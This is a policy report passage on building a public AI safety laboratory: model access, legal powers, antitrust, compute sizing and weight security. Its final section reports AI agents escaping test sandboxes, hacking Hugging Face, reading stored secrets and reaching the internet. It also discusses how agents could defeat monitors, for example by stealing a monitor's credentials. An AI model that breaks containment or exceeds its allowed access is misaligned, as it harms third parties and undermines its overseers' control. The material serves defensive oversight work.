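The official reason is fairly strong for a model that is good at finding security flaws, because each additional person given access before the flaws are fixed is another possible source of leaks. It would justify letting American agencies start first. It would less clearly justify making an allied government's testers wait until the review was over, especially when British networks would face the same attacks.

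Washington had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give UK AISI models before release without displeasing the administration. Butcher (2026) called the change a big win for Britain in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. By 1 December the institute was publishing tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, although that doesn't show when OpenAI first provided the model.

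According to these accounts, a request was enough to interrupt access that the institute had taken almost three years to build. An American laboratory would be less vulnerable to such a request about American models, but a British or international one would remain exposed even if it had good relations with the companies. Its host government would also need an understanding with the US government, ideally one that let both countries' testers start on the same day.

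### Signs of poor access

A developer can deliver a model on Monday, release it on Friday and truthfully announce that a government institute tested it first. The laboratory should therefore publish the date it got working access and how many business days it had before release. It should also publish its request limits, because a month of access with a low limit may allow fewer runs than a week with a high one.

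If testing starts early, the developer may go on training the model during the 20 business days, so the version that reaches customers may differ from the one the laboratory examined. A sensible compromise would be to start on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one. To let the laboratory check that it has the final version, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if any of them changes. A laboratory that can use the model only through an interface cannot see which weights it is testing, so it would need a trusted inspector or an enclave to compare the codes. The laboratory would also have to record the safeguards and settings, since these can change a model's behaviour while the weights stay the same.

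Control over publication is harder to detect from outside. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues describe the general scope and terms of their investigation, but it could remove any other non-public information. It limited them to publishing thirty extracts of raw reasoning, though their private report to the company had contained more than a hundred. They could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe, and they reported that it had not. OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day as their public report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and the investigators had not seen it beforehand.

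One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* accused OpenAI of demanding extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The investigators were grateful for the access and thought it set an excellent precedent. Both reactions seem fair, since OpenAI showed outsiders far more of a serious failure than companies usually do, but the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance.

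A company can influence a report without having the right to veto it. METR's four participants could not block its public risk report, yet METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. A public laboratory might have a more secure budget than METR, but it would face the same pressure whenever it wanted access to a company's next model.

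The laboratory could reduce that pressure by agreeing on terms with the developer before either side knows the results. The developer would get a fixed period to mark trade secrets and dangerous details. The laboratory would publish everything else and list any access it had requested but not received. If a developer withdrew partway through, the laboratory would announce that too. Some developers would refuse to sign, so the laboratory might have to begin with those that already expect to do well.

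## Giving the laboratory legal powers

A developer that refuses such terms drops out of the laboratory's research, and the developers with the most to hide are probably the likeliest to refuse. A legislature could close that gap by giving the laboratory legal powers. Proposals to do so often bundle together five different ones:

1. to obtain a model, with a stated kind of access
2. to demand documents and reports of incidents
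3. to enter offices or inspect computers
4. to publish findings without the developer's consent
5. to stop a developer from releasing a model, or make it withdraw one

A public body can have the power to enter sites, run tests, subpoena records and publish its findings without being a regulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, has all four powers but cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. It sends recommendations to the Department of Transportation, which must reply within 90 days and may reject them. However, the board mostly acts after a crash, when few people doubt that somebody should investigate, whereas a laboratory would want similar powers over products that have not yet hurt anyone.

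### Which powers research needs

The power to obtain models would help most with studies that compare developers. If a study needs checkpoints saved during training from four developers, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing to provide them, the chance that all four agree is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Companies that refuse will also tend to differ from those that agree, so a study of three volunteers may give a misleading picture of the industry.

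However, a developer would have to hand over only what an order describes, so for this study the law would have to name the saved stages and the code of the automated graders. The researchers would still need an engineer to explain the files, and useful help is hard to compel by law.

Incident reports can mislead researchers if some companies report more fully than others. If one developer has 20 incidents in a year and reports them all, while another has 50 and reports five, the first appears to have four times as many incidents when it actually had fewer than half as many. A legal duty to report incidents, with a common definition of an incident, would reduce this problem if someone occasionally checked the reports.

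Requiring reports by law works less well for near misses, because the people who know about them can usually keep quiet. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, asked pilots to report their own close calls, but many feared punishment. The next year NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes the names, and the regulator normally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an accidental violation. An AI law could copy this arrangement by requiring developers to report serious harm to a regulator, while letting their staff report near misses to the laboratory in confidence.

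Researchers rarely need to enter a company's building without its consent. Such entry is most useful when someone suspects the company is lying, for example about its logs or which version of a model it sells, and investigating that is closer to policing than to research. In the United States, entry would also often require a warrant, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace-safety inspectors need one when a business refuses to let them in. A regulator could carry out these inspections and bring the laboratory's experts along.

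Research depends more on the power to publish. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government gives no running commentary on models being tested (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). A company that turns the institute down therefore risks little embarrassment. A legal duty to publish refused requests would put pressure on companies without forcing them to hand anything over.

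Publishing the laboratory's findings could reveal developers' trade secrets. In 1984 the US Supreme Court considered safety data that the chemical company Monsanto had given the government to get its pesticides approved. The court held that trade secrets are property, so the company could claim compensation if the government had promised to keep the data confidential and then disclosed it. It could not claim compensation for data it had submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. Legislators should therefore settle what the laboratory may publish before it receives any models.

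The power to stop a release would change the laboratory most. Suppose that one model in 20 is too dangerous to release, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but also flags 10% of the safe ones. The chance that a flagged model is really dangerous is

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

This test is useful to a researcher because it picks out the models worth a closer look, but a regulator that blocked every flagged model would be wrong about two times in three. If the laboratory had to defend each result in court, it would come to prefer well-established tests to new ones, and developers would send lawyers to meetings that engineers now attend.

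Someone still has to act when the laboratory's tests give bad results. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, criticises UK AISI for being disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they do harm. Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports that members of the House of Lords have called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. These powers could belong to a regulator or a minister who uses the laboratory's evidence, as the American aviation regulator uses crash investigators' findings.

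### Voluntary cooperation or compulsion

Supporters of voluntary cooperation argue that it is faster and that companies are more open when they have less to fear. The UK AI Security Institute started testing models without waiting for a statute, and OpenAI showed it unfinished safeguards. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to mandate requirements. It would rather work with developers on good practice that could later become the basis of formal standards.

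British ministers also worry that companies could leave. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that a legal step might end Britain's access to frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials reportedly fear that even creating a new regulator could end UK AISI's early access.

The argument for legal powers starts from the risk that companies will stop cooperating voluntarily. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. A company can refuse, deliver a model too late for serious tests, or share only the models and documents that make it look good, without necessarily breaking a voluntary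 agreement.

Some companies also want testing to be compulsory. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for mandatory third-party testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) argues that governments should be required to test the most advanced models before release. It proposes that companies and independent assessors do the rest of the testing, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows.

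A developer may sincerely want a law requiring testing because of the free-rider problem. If testing takes four weeks and only one company volunteers, that company gives its rivals a four-week advantage. If every company has to wait, it loses much less. A company may also want the law because it can afford compliance better than its smaller competitors. Microsoft's proposal would limit this advantage by applying the duty only to "frontier-defining" models.

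The two sides are partly talking about different powers, ordering access and blocking a product. OpenAI's openness with UK AISI is evidence that companies confide in testers who cannot block a product, but it doesn't show that they would stop confiding in testers who could only order access. A reasonable compromise would be for the laboratory to negotiate first and order access only after a refusal or a long delay. Companies would then know that refusing gains them little, though the laboratory might have to issue an occasional order to keep the threat credible.

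### The United States

Developers currently choose whether to let the federal government test their frontier models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs a group of national security officials to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The officials finished the testing framework by its deadline in early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

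A model that meets a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks a participating developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days (four weeks) as enough for most evaluations. By that standard, 30 days would be enough, but only if the government gets nearly all of them.

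The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first and that the agencies make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on developers for money.

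That change would make the tests more credible, but it would not turn the programme into a public safety laboratory. The tests cover only cyber abilities, their results are classified, and developers can decline to take part. The order also does not assign anyone to find out why a model misbehaves.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed much stronger powers in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, which could include code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee, and Congress has not passed it.

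The bill is severe, but it would punish a company for refusing to cooperate, not for failing a test. It uses the threat of a ban to obtain models without giving the testers a general power to reject them. The department would also have to draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight, which could add that power later. Developers would probably worry most about the demand for model weights, which the department would not need for most evaluations.

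A US president may be able to compel some disclosure without a new law. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial supplies for national defence, to require developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a laboratory that relied on it to obtain data would have lost that legal basis after 15 months.

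States have gone further on incident reports. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may but need not pass them to the federal government. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, observes that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. It would help a public laboratory if California shared the reports routinely, in a format that other states could adopt.

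### The United Kingdom

Britain has no law on the safety of frontier models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when a public assessment contradicts a company's own.

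The committee lists the lack of a statutory power to obtain models separately from the lack of independent checks on safety claims, compulsory incident reports and a power to halt deployment. Parliament could therefore give UK AISI guaranteed access to models and leave the rest for later. That would not satisfy the MPs, who also want a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and think that the government, answering to Parliament, should decide which risks are acceptable. UK AISI's job would then be to supply evidence.

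In an interview 18 days later, Reynolds rejected a central part of this programme, the legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He thinks it would be counterproductive and that no country could pass such a law alone. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Both can be right, because companies could respond to such a law by not selling there.

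The government has meanwhile asked for a power that might do some of the same things. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand how AI incidents happen and prevent more of them, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. A week earlier, the AI minister had told Parliament that the government was considering how to identify and report near misses (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

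Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as much broader. On this reading, if an energy company used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to test its own models, and punish it for not complying. Smith objects that Parliament would have had only about a day to examine these powers.

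The two accounts are compatible, because a government can ask for a wide power and plan to use it modestly. The approach also fits the government's view that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, which Narayan (2026) sets out in *Artificial Intelligence*. But a power that begins with essential services is an awkward basis for research. It would cover a model that a power station uses, and might not cover an unreleased model that shows how a fault in the first one arose.

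### The European Union

Of the three, the EU has the strongest powers. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and order access to a model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to it. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

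The Commission can order an evaluation to check whether a developer is obeying the Act when the developer's documents are not enough to tell. It can also order one to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause across the EU. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, so a public laboratory could take part. However, a study of why four companies' agents cheat would qualify only if the Commission could connect it to a systemic risk. The company's staff might also volunteer very little information, because the experts would be working for an institution that can fine the company.

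Lawyers disagree about how far these powers extend to a company's own research. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The model mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face was for internal research only, so on a plain reading of the exemption the Act did not apply to it.

One reply is that the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and that duty would mean little if everything before the sale were exempt. Another is that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI was already selling it in Europe, so the exemption would not protect it. A third is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That last reply seems weaker than it sounds, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose,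 and attacking Hugging Face was not what anyone intended the agents to do.

The dispute matters more as companies do more with models they never sell. In its November letter to the prime minister, UK AISI warned that companies now use AI to build their next models (quoted in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). If the broad reading of the exemption wins, the Commission could inspect the final product but would have no right to see the models used to build it.

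### What a government can compel from abroad

A government can make rules for products sold in its territory, even if the seller is foreign. It generally cannot send inspectors into another country or seize a computer there without that country's consent. It can fine the seller, seize the seller's local property, or keep the product off the market. Most frontier developers are headquartered in the United States or China, so other governments have to rely mainly on these methods.

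Whether legal powers are enough depends on what the government asks for. A company will stay in a market if the profit it earns there exceeds the cost of complying. Britain accounts for about 3% of the world economy and the EU for about a sixth. Suppose a developer's annual profit of $30 billion is split in those proportions, with $900 million coming from Britain and $5 billion from the EU. If a test delayed a new model in Britain by four weeks, it would put at most about $70 million of profit at risk, and many customers would use the older model in the meantime. The company would probably stay. If Britain asked for a copy of the model's weights, the company might compare $900 million with the value of its whole business, and leave.

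Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith cites this as a sign that regulation is already slowing access. But Britain has no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes, such as data protection rules or companies' habit of launching at home first. If the same causes produce 7% in the EU, its additional rules account for four percentage points at most.

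Restricting market access gives a laboratory less control over when it sees a model. If Britain barred a company from selling a model to British customers until UK AISI had tested it, the company could still release the model in America first and start the British test later. British customers would still benefit from the test, but the laboratory would have lost the chance to find problems before anyone used the model. If the developer had published the weights, people in Britain could download them despite the sales ban.

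A government has more leverage over a company that has staff or equipment in its territory. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law could apply directly to its offices and researchers. The law might not reach model weights stored abroad and controlled by the American parent company. A tough law could also lead a company to move abroad the work that the laboratory most wants to see.

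A company's home government can override the laboratory's legal powers. In September the White House interrupted British testing simply by asking the companies, and it could have used export controls if they had refused. A British statute would then have left Anthropic and OpenAI facing incompatible demands from two governments, and they would probably have obeyed the one that could harm them more. MLex reports that the Commons science committee concluded from American restrictions on advanced models that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology.

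Even with strong domestic powers, Britain would therefore still need an understanding with the US government. An American laboratory would have the same problem with Chinese developers. The Commons business committee hopes for a wider agreement, and has asked for evidence on the part Britain could play in securing a global convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027.

### Antitrust law

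Competition law limits what the developers can do together, with or without a laboratory. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those that fix prices, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Safety research involves exchanges at both ends of that range. Developers who share a description of an accident, or a jailbreak so that everyone can block it, reveal little that would help them avoid competing with each other. Sharing release dates, prices or plans to buy computing power is much riskier, and sharing training methods falls in between. An agreement that nobody will release a model until all of them have met a standard is especially open to legal challenge, because it limits what customers can buy.

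A good motive is not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

Carmakers' joint work on pollution has twice led to an antitrust case. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed in technical meetings not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could make the same mistake by agreeing on a safety standard that none of them then tries to exceed.

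Shared standards can also exclude rivals. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with 230 new members to vote down plastic pipe. The Supreme Court held that they were not immune from antitrust liability. SAFA, the companies' planned standards authority, would face similar suspicion if its rules shut out open-weight models.

In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies that do research together some protection from antitrust suits. Courts have to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harms. If the members notify the government within 90 days of forming the venture, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual damage, instead of the usual three times that amount. The Act does not protect exchanges of prices or sales figures that the research doesn't require.

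A public convener lowers the antitrust risk but does not remove it. The Supreme Court decided in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved. Formal approval can give more protection. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can authorise competitors to make a voluntary agreement for national defence, which gives them a defence against antitrust claims if they follow the rules, including government supervision of their meetings.

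Developers can each send their data to the laboratory, which then publishes a combined result for everyone, so they never have to talk to each other. But if the laboratory privately tells each company when the others plan to release their models, it becomes a channel for the kind of exchange the law is meant to prevent. The staff should therefore remove release dates and commercial plans from anything the laboratory shares.

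Legal compulsion would also reduce the antitrust risk. Antitrust law applies mainly to agreements between competitors, and a company that hands over a model because a statute requires it has made no agreement with its rivals. A developer worried about both antitrust suits and free-riding may therefore prefer a narrow legal duty to a voluntary arrangement.

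## Building secure computing

Even with a right to study the developers' models, the laboratory needs processors to run them on and a site that a foreign intelligence service cannot easily break into, and the site is much harder to get than the processors.

### What the laboratory would compute

The laboratory would use most of its computing to run finished models, either asking them questions or letting them work as agents. It would also fine-tune models, read and alter their internal computations, and train small models to test ideas without using much computing.

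Training a frontier model is a far bigger job than any of these. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (another word for a weight) for each token, while running a model takes about two. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Suppose that the laboratory gives the same model the 1,020 agent runs calculated earlier for comparing cheating rates, and that each run uses 2.5 million tokens, UK AISI's cap for one of its cyber suites. The runs use 2.55 billion tokens in total, so training took about

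(6 × 15.6 trillion) / (2 × 2.55 billion) ≈ 18,000

times as much arithmetic as the tests. Processors work less efficiently when running models than when training them, so the real ratio is lower, but it would still be very large.

By the same rule, 128 processors, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, could train a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens in about 40 minutes. They would need more than 23 years to train Llama 3.1 405B. To study behaviour that appears only in very large models, the laboratory would have to use the developers' saved checkpoints.

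*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) suggested that people who check claims about a model may not always need as much computing power as its developer, because training a model takes more than running it.

### The estimate of 128 to 512 processors

In its plan for CAISI+, the Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that a cluster for testing frontier models would need only 128 to 512 of the best processors. Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1 405B, and xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000.

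The Federation credits the estimate to "other researchers" and gives no calculation. Its name for the cluster, the "Trusted AI Verification and Evaluation Cluster", suggests a link to the "trusted neutral cluster" that Shavit proposed in 2023. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes the purpose of Shavit's cluster as checking that the training run a developer reports would have produced the finished weights. Testing what a model does is a different job, so the estimate may not hold for a safety laboratory.

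The weights of a model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill 2 terabytes. Developers of the leading closed models keep the models' sizes secret, so this figure is only an illustration. Nvidia's H200 processor has 141 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Exacluster reveals one of the industry's first clusters based on Nvidia's H200*. Since 2,000 / 141 ≈ 14.2, the weights alone need 15 processors.

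A working copy also needs memory for the text it is processing, and it needs a lot when it handles many long tasks at once. With 32 processors per copy, about 2.5 terabytes are left for this. The cluster could then run 4 copies at the low end of the estimate and 16 at the high end.

Fine-tuning every parameter takes much more memory. For each one, the training software typically keeps a working value (2 bytes), the direction in which to change it (2 bytes), a more precise value (4 bytes) and two running averages (8 bytes). At 16 bytes per parameter, the model needs 32 terabytes of memory, which requires 227 processors, more than the smaller cluster has.

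Low-rank adaptation needs less memory because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. If the add-on has 1% as many parameters as the model, it needs about 0.3 terabytes beyond the 2 terabytes for the original weights.

| Job | Memory | Processors | Jobs at once on 128 | Jobs at once on 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run one copy, with room for long tasks | 4.5 TB | 32 | 4 | 16 |
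| Fine-tune a 1% add-on | at least 2.3 TB | at least 17 | up to 7 | up to 30 |
| Fine-tune every parameter | at least 32 TB | at least 227 | 0 | up to 2 |

An add-on is often enough to bring out an ability that a model's refusals hide, but it may not be enough to imitate a developer's own training. Experiments on how training changes a model could therefore require the larger cluster.

These processor counts are modest by industry standards. ExaAILabs, the company in the Tom's Hardware report, installed 144 H200s to build a search engine. Newer processors with more memory would reduce the count, and larger models would increase it.

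### How long agent tests take

Memory determines which jobs fit on the cluster, but an agent test that fits may still take too long. Each of an agent's many steps depends on the result of the one before, so adding processors does little to speed up a single run. At 50 tokens a second, a model would take about 14 hours to write 2.5 million tokens.

If the laboratory has *N* runs of *h* hours each, and *k* copies of the model that can each handle *s* runs at once, the tests take about

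*Nh* / (*ks*) hours.

If the laboratory wants to compare five developers' models, with 1,020 runs each, and each copy can handle 20 runs at once, the smaller cluster would take 5,100 × 14 / (4 × 20) ≈ 890 hours, or 37 days. The larger one would take about nine days. The smaller cluster would therefore miss the EU code's deadline of 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days. If long runs use so much memory that each copy can handle only five at once, both times would quadruple, and the larger cluster would miss the deadline too.

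Real tests can also take a long time. In the July cyber test that Willison describes, UK AISI's 122 attempts took about four days. At that pace, 1,020 attempts would take more than a month, although the institute may have been able to go faster.

The estimate therefore seems about right for a laboratory that tests one or two models at a time. A laboratory that compares several developers' agents should treat 512 processors as a minimum, especially if its researchers need the same machines for experiments.

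### Protecting weights from the most capable states

The term Security Level 5 (SL-5) comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It means protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to one by 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

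Their draft standard has several layers of protection:

1. The computers are on a network with no outside connection (an air gap), in buildings that follow the rules for rooms holding secret intelligence.
2. The weights stay in a "weight enclave", a separate group of computers in one building with extra protection. It is much larger than the secure enclave inside a chip.
3. Only code that has passed tests and carries an approved digital signature can run there.
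4. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, as a last defence if the others fail.
5. People work in pairs in the most sensitive areas, and two of them must approve any critical operation on a protected model.

These rules suit a fixed test better than open-ended research. Someone studying a model's internal computations may rewrite a program ten times a day, and each version would need testing and signing.

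The limit on outgoing data would also make it harder to study a model's activations. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token, the activations take up 2 megabytes for one token and 2 terabytes for a million, as much as the whole two-trillion-parameter model. With a limit of 100 megabytes a day, researchers could take out the activations for only 50 tokens a day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Researchers would have to analyze the activations inside the enclave and take out summaries. A developer with a strict limit would face the same problem if it tried to send activations to the laboratory from its own site.

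The draft is version 0.1, from March 2026. The task force behind it wants developers to be able to reach SL-5 by 2028 or 2029, and it concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. Nvidia's Blackwell processors still rely on the host computer's main processor for some protections, and the security designs of commercial chips do not cover physical attacks. The task force is also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. A public laboratory would have an advantage in vetting because a government can run its own security clearances.

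RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, concluding that organisations could build SL-5 centres today with proven technology. However, these centres would only run trained models, with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. A public laboratory could use such a centre for standard tests fairly soon, but would probably have to wait longer for a site where researchers can retrain models and change the software every day.

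Ordinary data centres offer much less protection. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that they are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. NIST, the American standards agency, has only recently started to identify the gaps, and released a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* for comment in July 2026.

Specialists also consider some of the basic technology unfinished. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked industry leaders, officials and experts what mattered most. Hardware enclaves for weights and code came fourth, and tamper-resistant modules for storing weights came eighth. Some of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell AI security services, but a solved problem would probably not rank so high.

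### Several rivals' weights in one place

A laboratory that holds several developers' weights gives thieves a reason to attack it instead of any one company. Suppose that each of five developers has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, that the laboratory has a 1% chance, and that the thefts are independent. If the laboratory keeps a copy of each model, each developer's risk rises from 5% to about 6%. But the chance that all five models are stolen in a year rises from about one in three million to about one in a hundred.

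Assuming independence exaggerates the difference, because developers share many suppliers and a flaw in one supplier's product could expose them all. But an attacker would put more effort into a site with five models than into a site with one, so a 1% risk is plausible only if the laboratory is much better protected than the developers.

If a developer has spent heavily on security and a rival has not, it gains little from a shared site that is only as secure as the average developer's. It will want the shared site to be at least as secure as its own.

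The laboratory can reduce the danger from a break-in by holding only one developer's weights at a time. For most comparisons, it can test one model for four weeks, keep the results, and erase the weights before receiving the next model. Someone who broke in for a day would find one model, though an intruder who stayed hidden for months could still collect several.

### Where to run the models

The Federation wants CAISI+ to have its own air-gapped SL-5 facility for analysing weights, plus access to the Department of Energy's computers for less sensitive work. It warns that if CAISI+ lacks a secure enough cluster, it could not host model weights without an unacceptable risk of theft, which would severely limit its evaluations. Construction would start only after a year, so CAISI+ would lack such a cluster for at least its first year or two.

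National laboratory computers are available sooner. The Department of Energy already attacks AI models on its testbeds to find weaknesses, and it presents the testbeds as a neutral platform that can hold sensitive data. They would suit classified tests particularly well. The Federation of American Scientists also proposes using Energy and Defense Department sites for top-secret work that the Commerce Department cannot originate.

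Permission to hold secret data does not mean that a site meets the SL-5 standard. The Federation cites a warning from the consultancy Gladstone AI that no existing data centre is secure enough to stop states from stealing the most powerful models. A developer might reasonably let a national laboratory run a model that is already on sale but refuse to send the laboratory its next model.

The third choice is to leave the weights with each developer and run the tests there. This creates no new copy to steal, and the developer supplies the processors. However, the laboratory is only as safe as the developer's site, and a developer that is short of processors may give the laboratory's tests the lowest priority. An access agreement should therefore reserve processor-hours for the laboratory.

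A trial with UK AISI and Anthropic showed how a secure enclave can keep each side's confidential material from the other. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that OpenMined, which develops privacy software, put Anthropic's model and the institute's biology questions into an enclave. The test took less than two hours. Anthropic could see the code that fed in the questions but not the questions themselves, and the institute never received the model's weights.

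*Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first such test, with cryptographic guarantees, of a proprietary frontier-class model. The next step is to run one test across many connected machines, because the largest models no longer fit on one. A server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so the two-trillion-parameter model would need at least two servers, and the connection between them would also need protection.

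Leaving the weights with the developers seems the best way to start, because it avoids pooling them and does not depend on a building that may take years to finish. The laboratory could use ordinary computers for open-weight models and small experiments, and DOE machines for classified work on models whose developers agree. A facility of its own would be most useful for research that a developer could otherwise watch or interfere with, such as checking whether the developer is being honest about its model. Without one, the laboratory will have to do that work on the developer's premises.

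### Keeping tested agents contained

The laboratory also has to stop the agents it tests from escaping. Several organisations failed to do this in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack, Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. OpenAI disclosed separate incidents at two outside testing partners, where its models had exceeded the tests' intended limits and reached the public internet.

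The causes differed. OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. In three cases involving Claude models, an outside evaluator had left an internet connection open by mistake. UK AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose.

The 19 unauthorised actions in UK AISI's test came from 10 of its 122 runs. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and contained the incident within about an hour. It knows of no real-world harm. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online.

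OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool. A similar failure would put more at risk in a laboratory that held rival companies' model weights, because one company's agent might reach another company's model. The SL-5 draft does not yet include measures specifically against misaligned models, although many of its defences against spies would help.

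One sensible precaution is to keep the machines where an agent runs its commands separate from everything valuable. *Thomson* (2026) describes a developer's platform that does this. Its agent tests use UK AISI's Inspect software and run in sandboxes with no route to the internet or the company's internal systems. The sandboxes are on a separate cluster from the processors that run the models.

One barrier is unlikely to be enough for a laboratory that runs thousands of tests. Suppose that an agent gets past the sandbox in one run out of 10,000. Over the 5,100 runs in the five-model comparison, the chance of at least one escape is

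1 − 0.9999^5,100 ≈ 40%.

If a monitor stops 95% of the agents that get past the sandbox, the chance that an agent gets past both defences falls to about 2.5%. This holds only if they fail for different reasons. An agent that steals the monitor's credentials may be able to get past both.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. It added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of practices:

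- Seal off the internet by default, and check this before every evaluation.
- Let the model try to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Make sure that the task is solvable, because agents faced with an impossible one tend to look for a way around it.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stop the run if it goes out of bounds.

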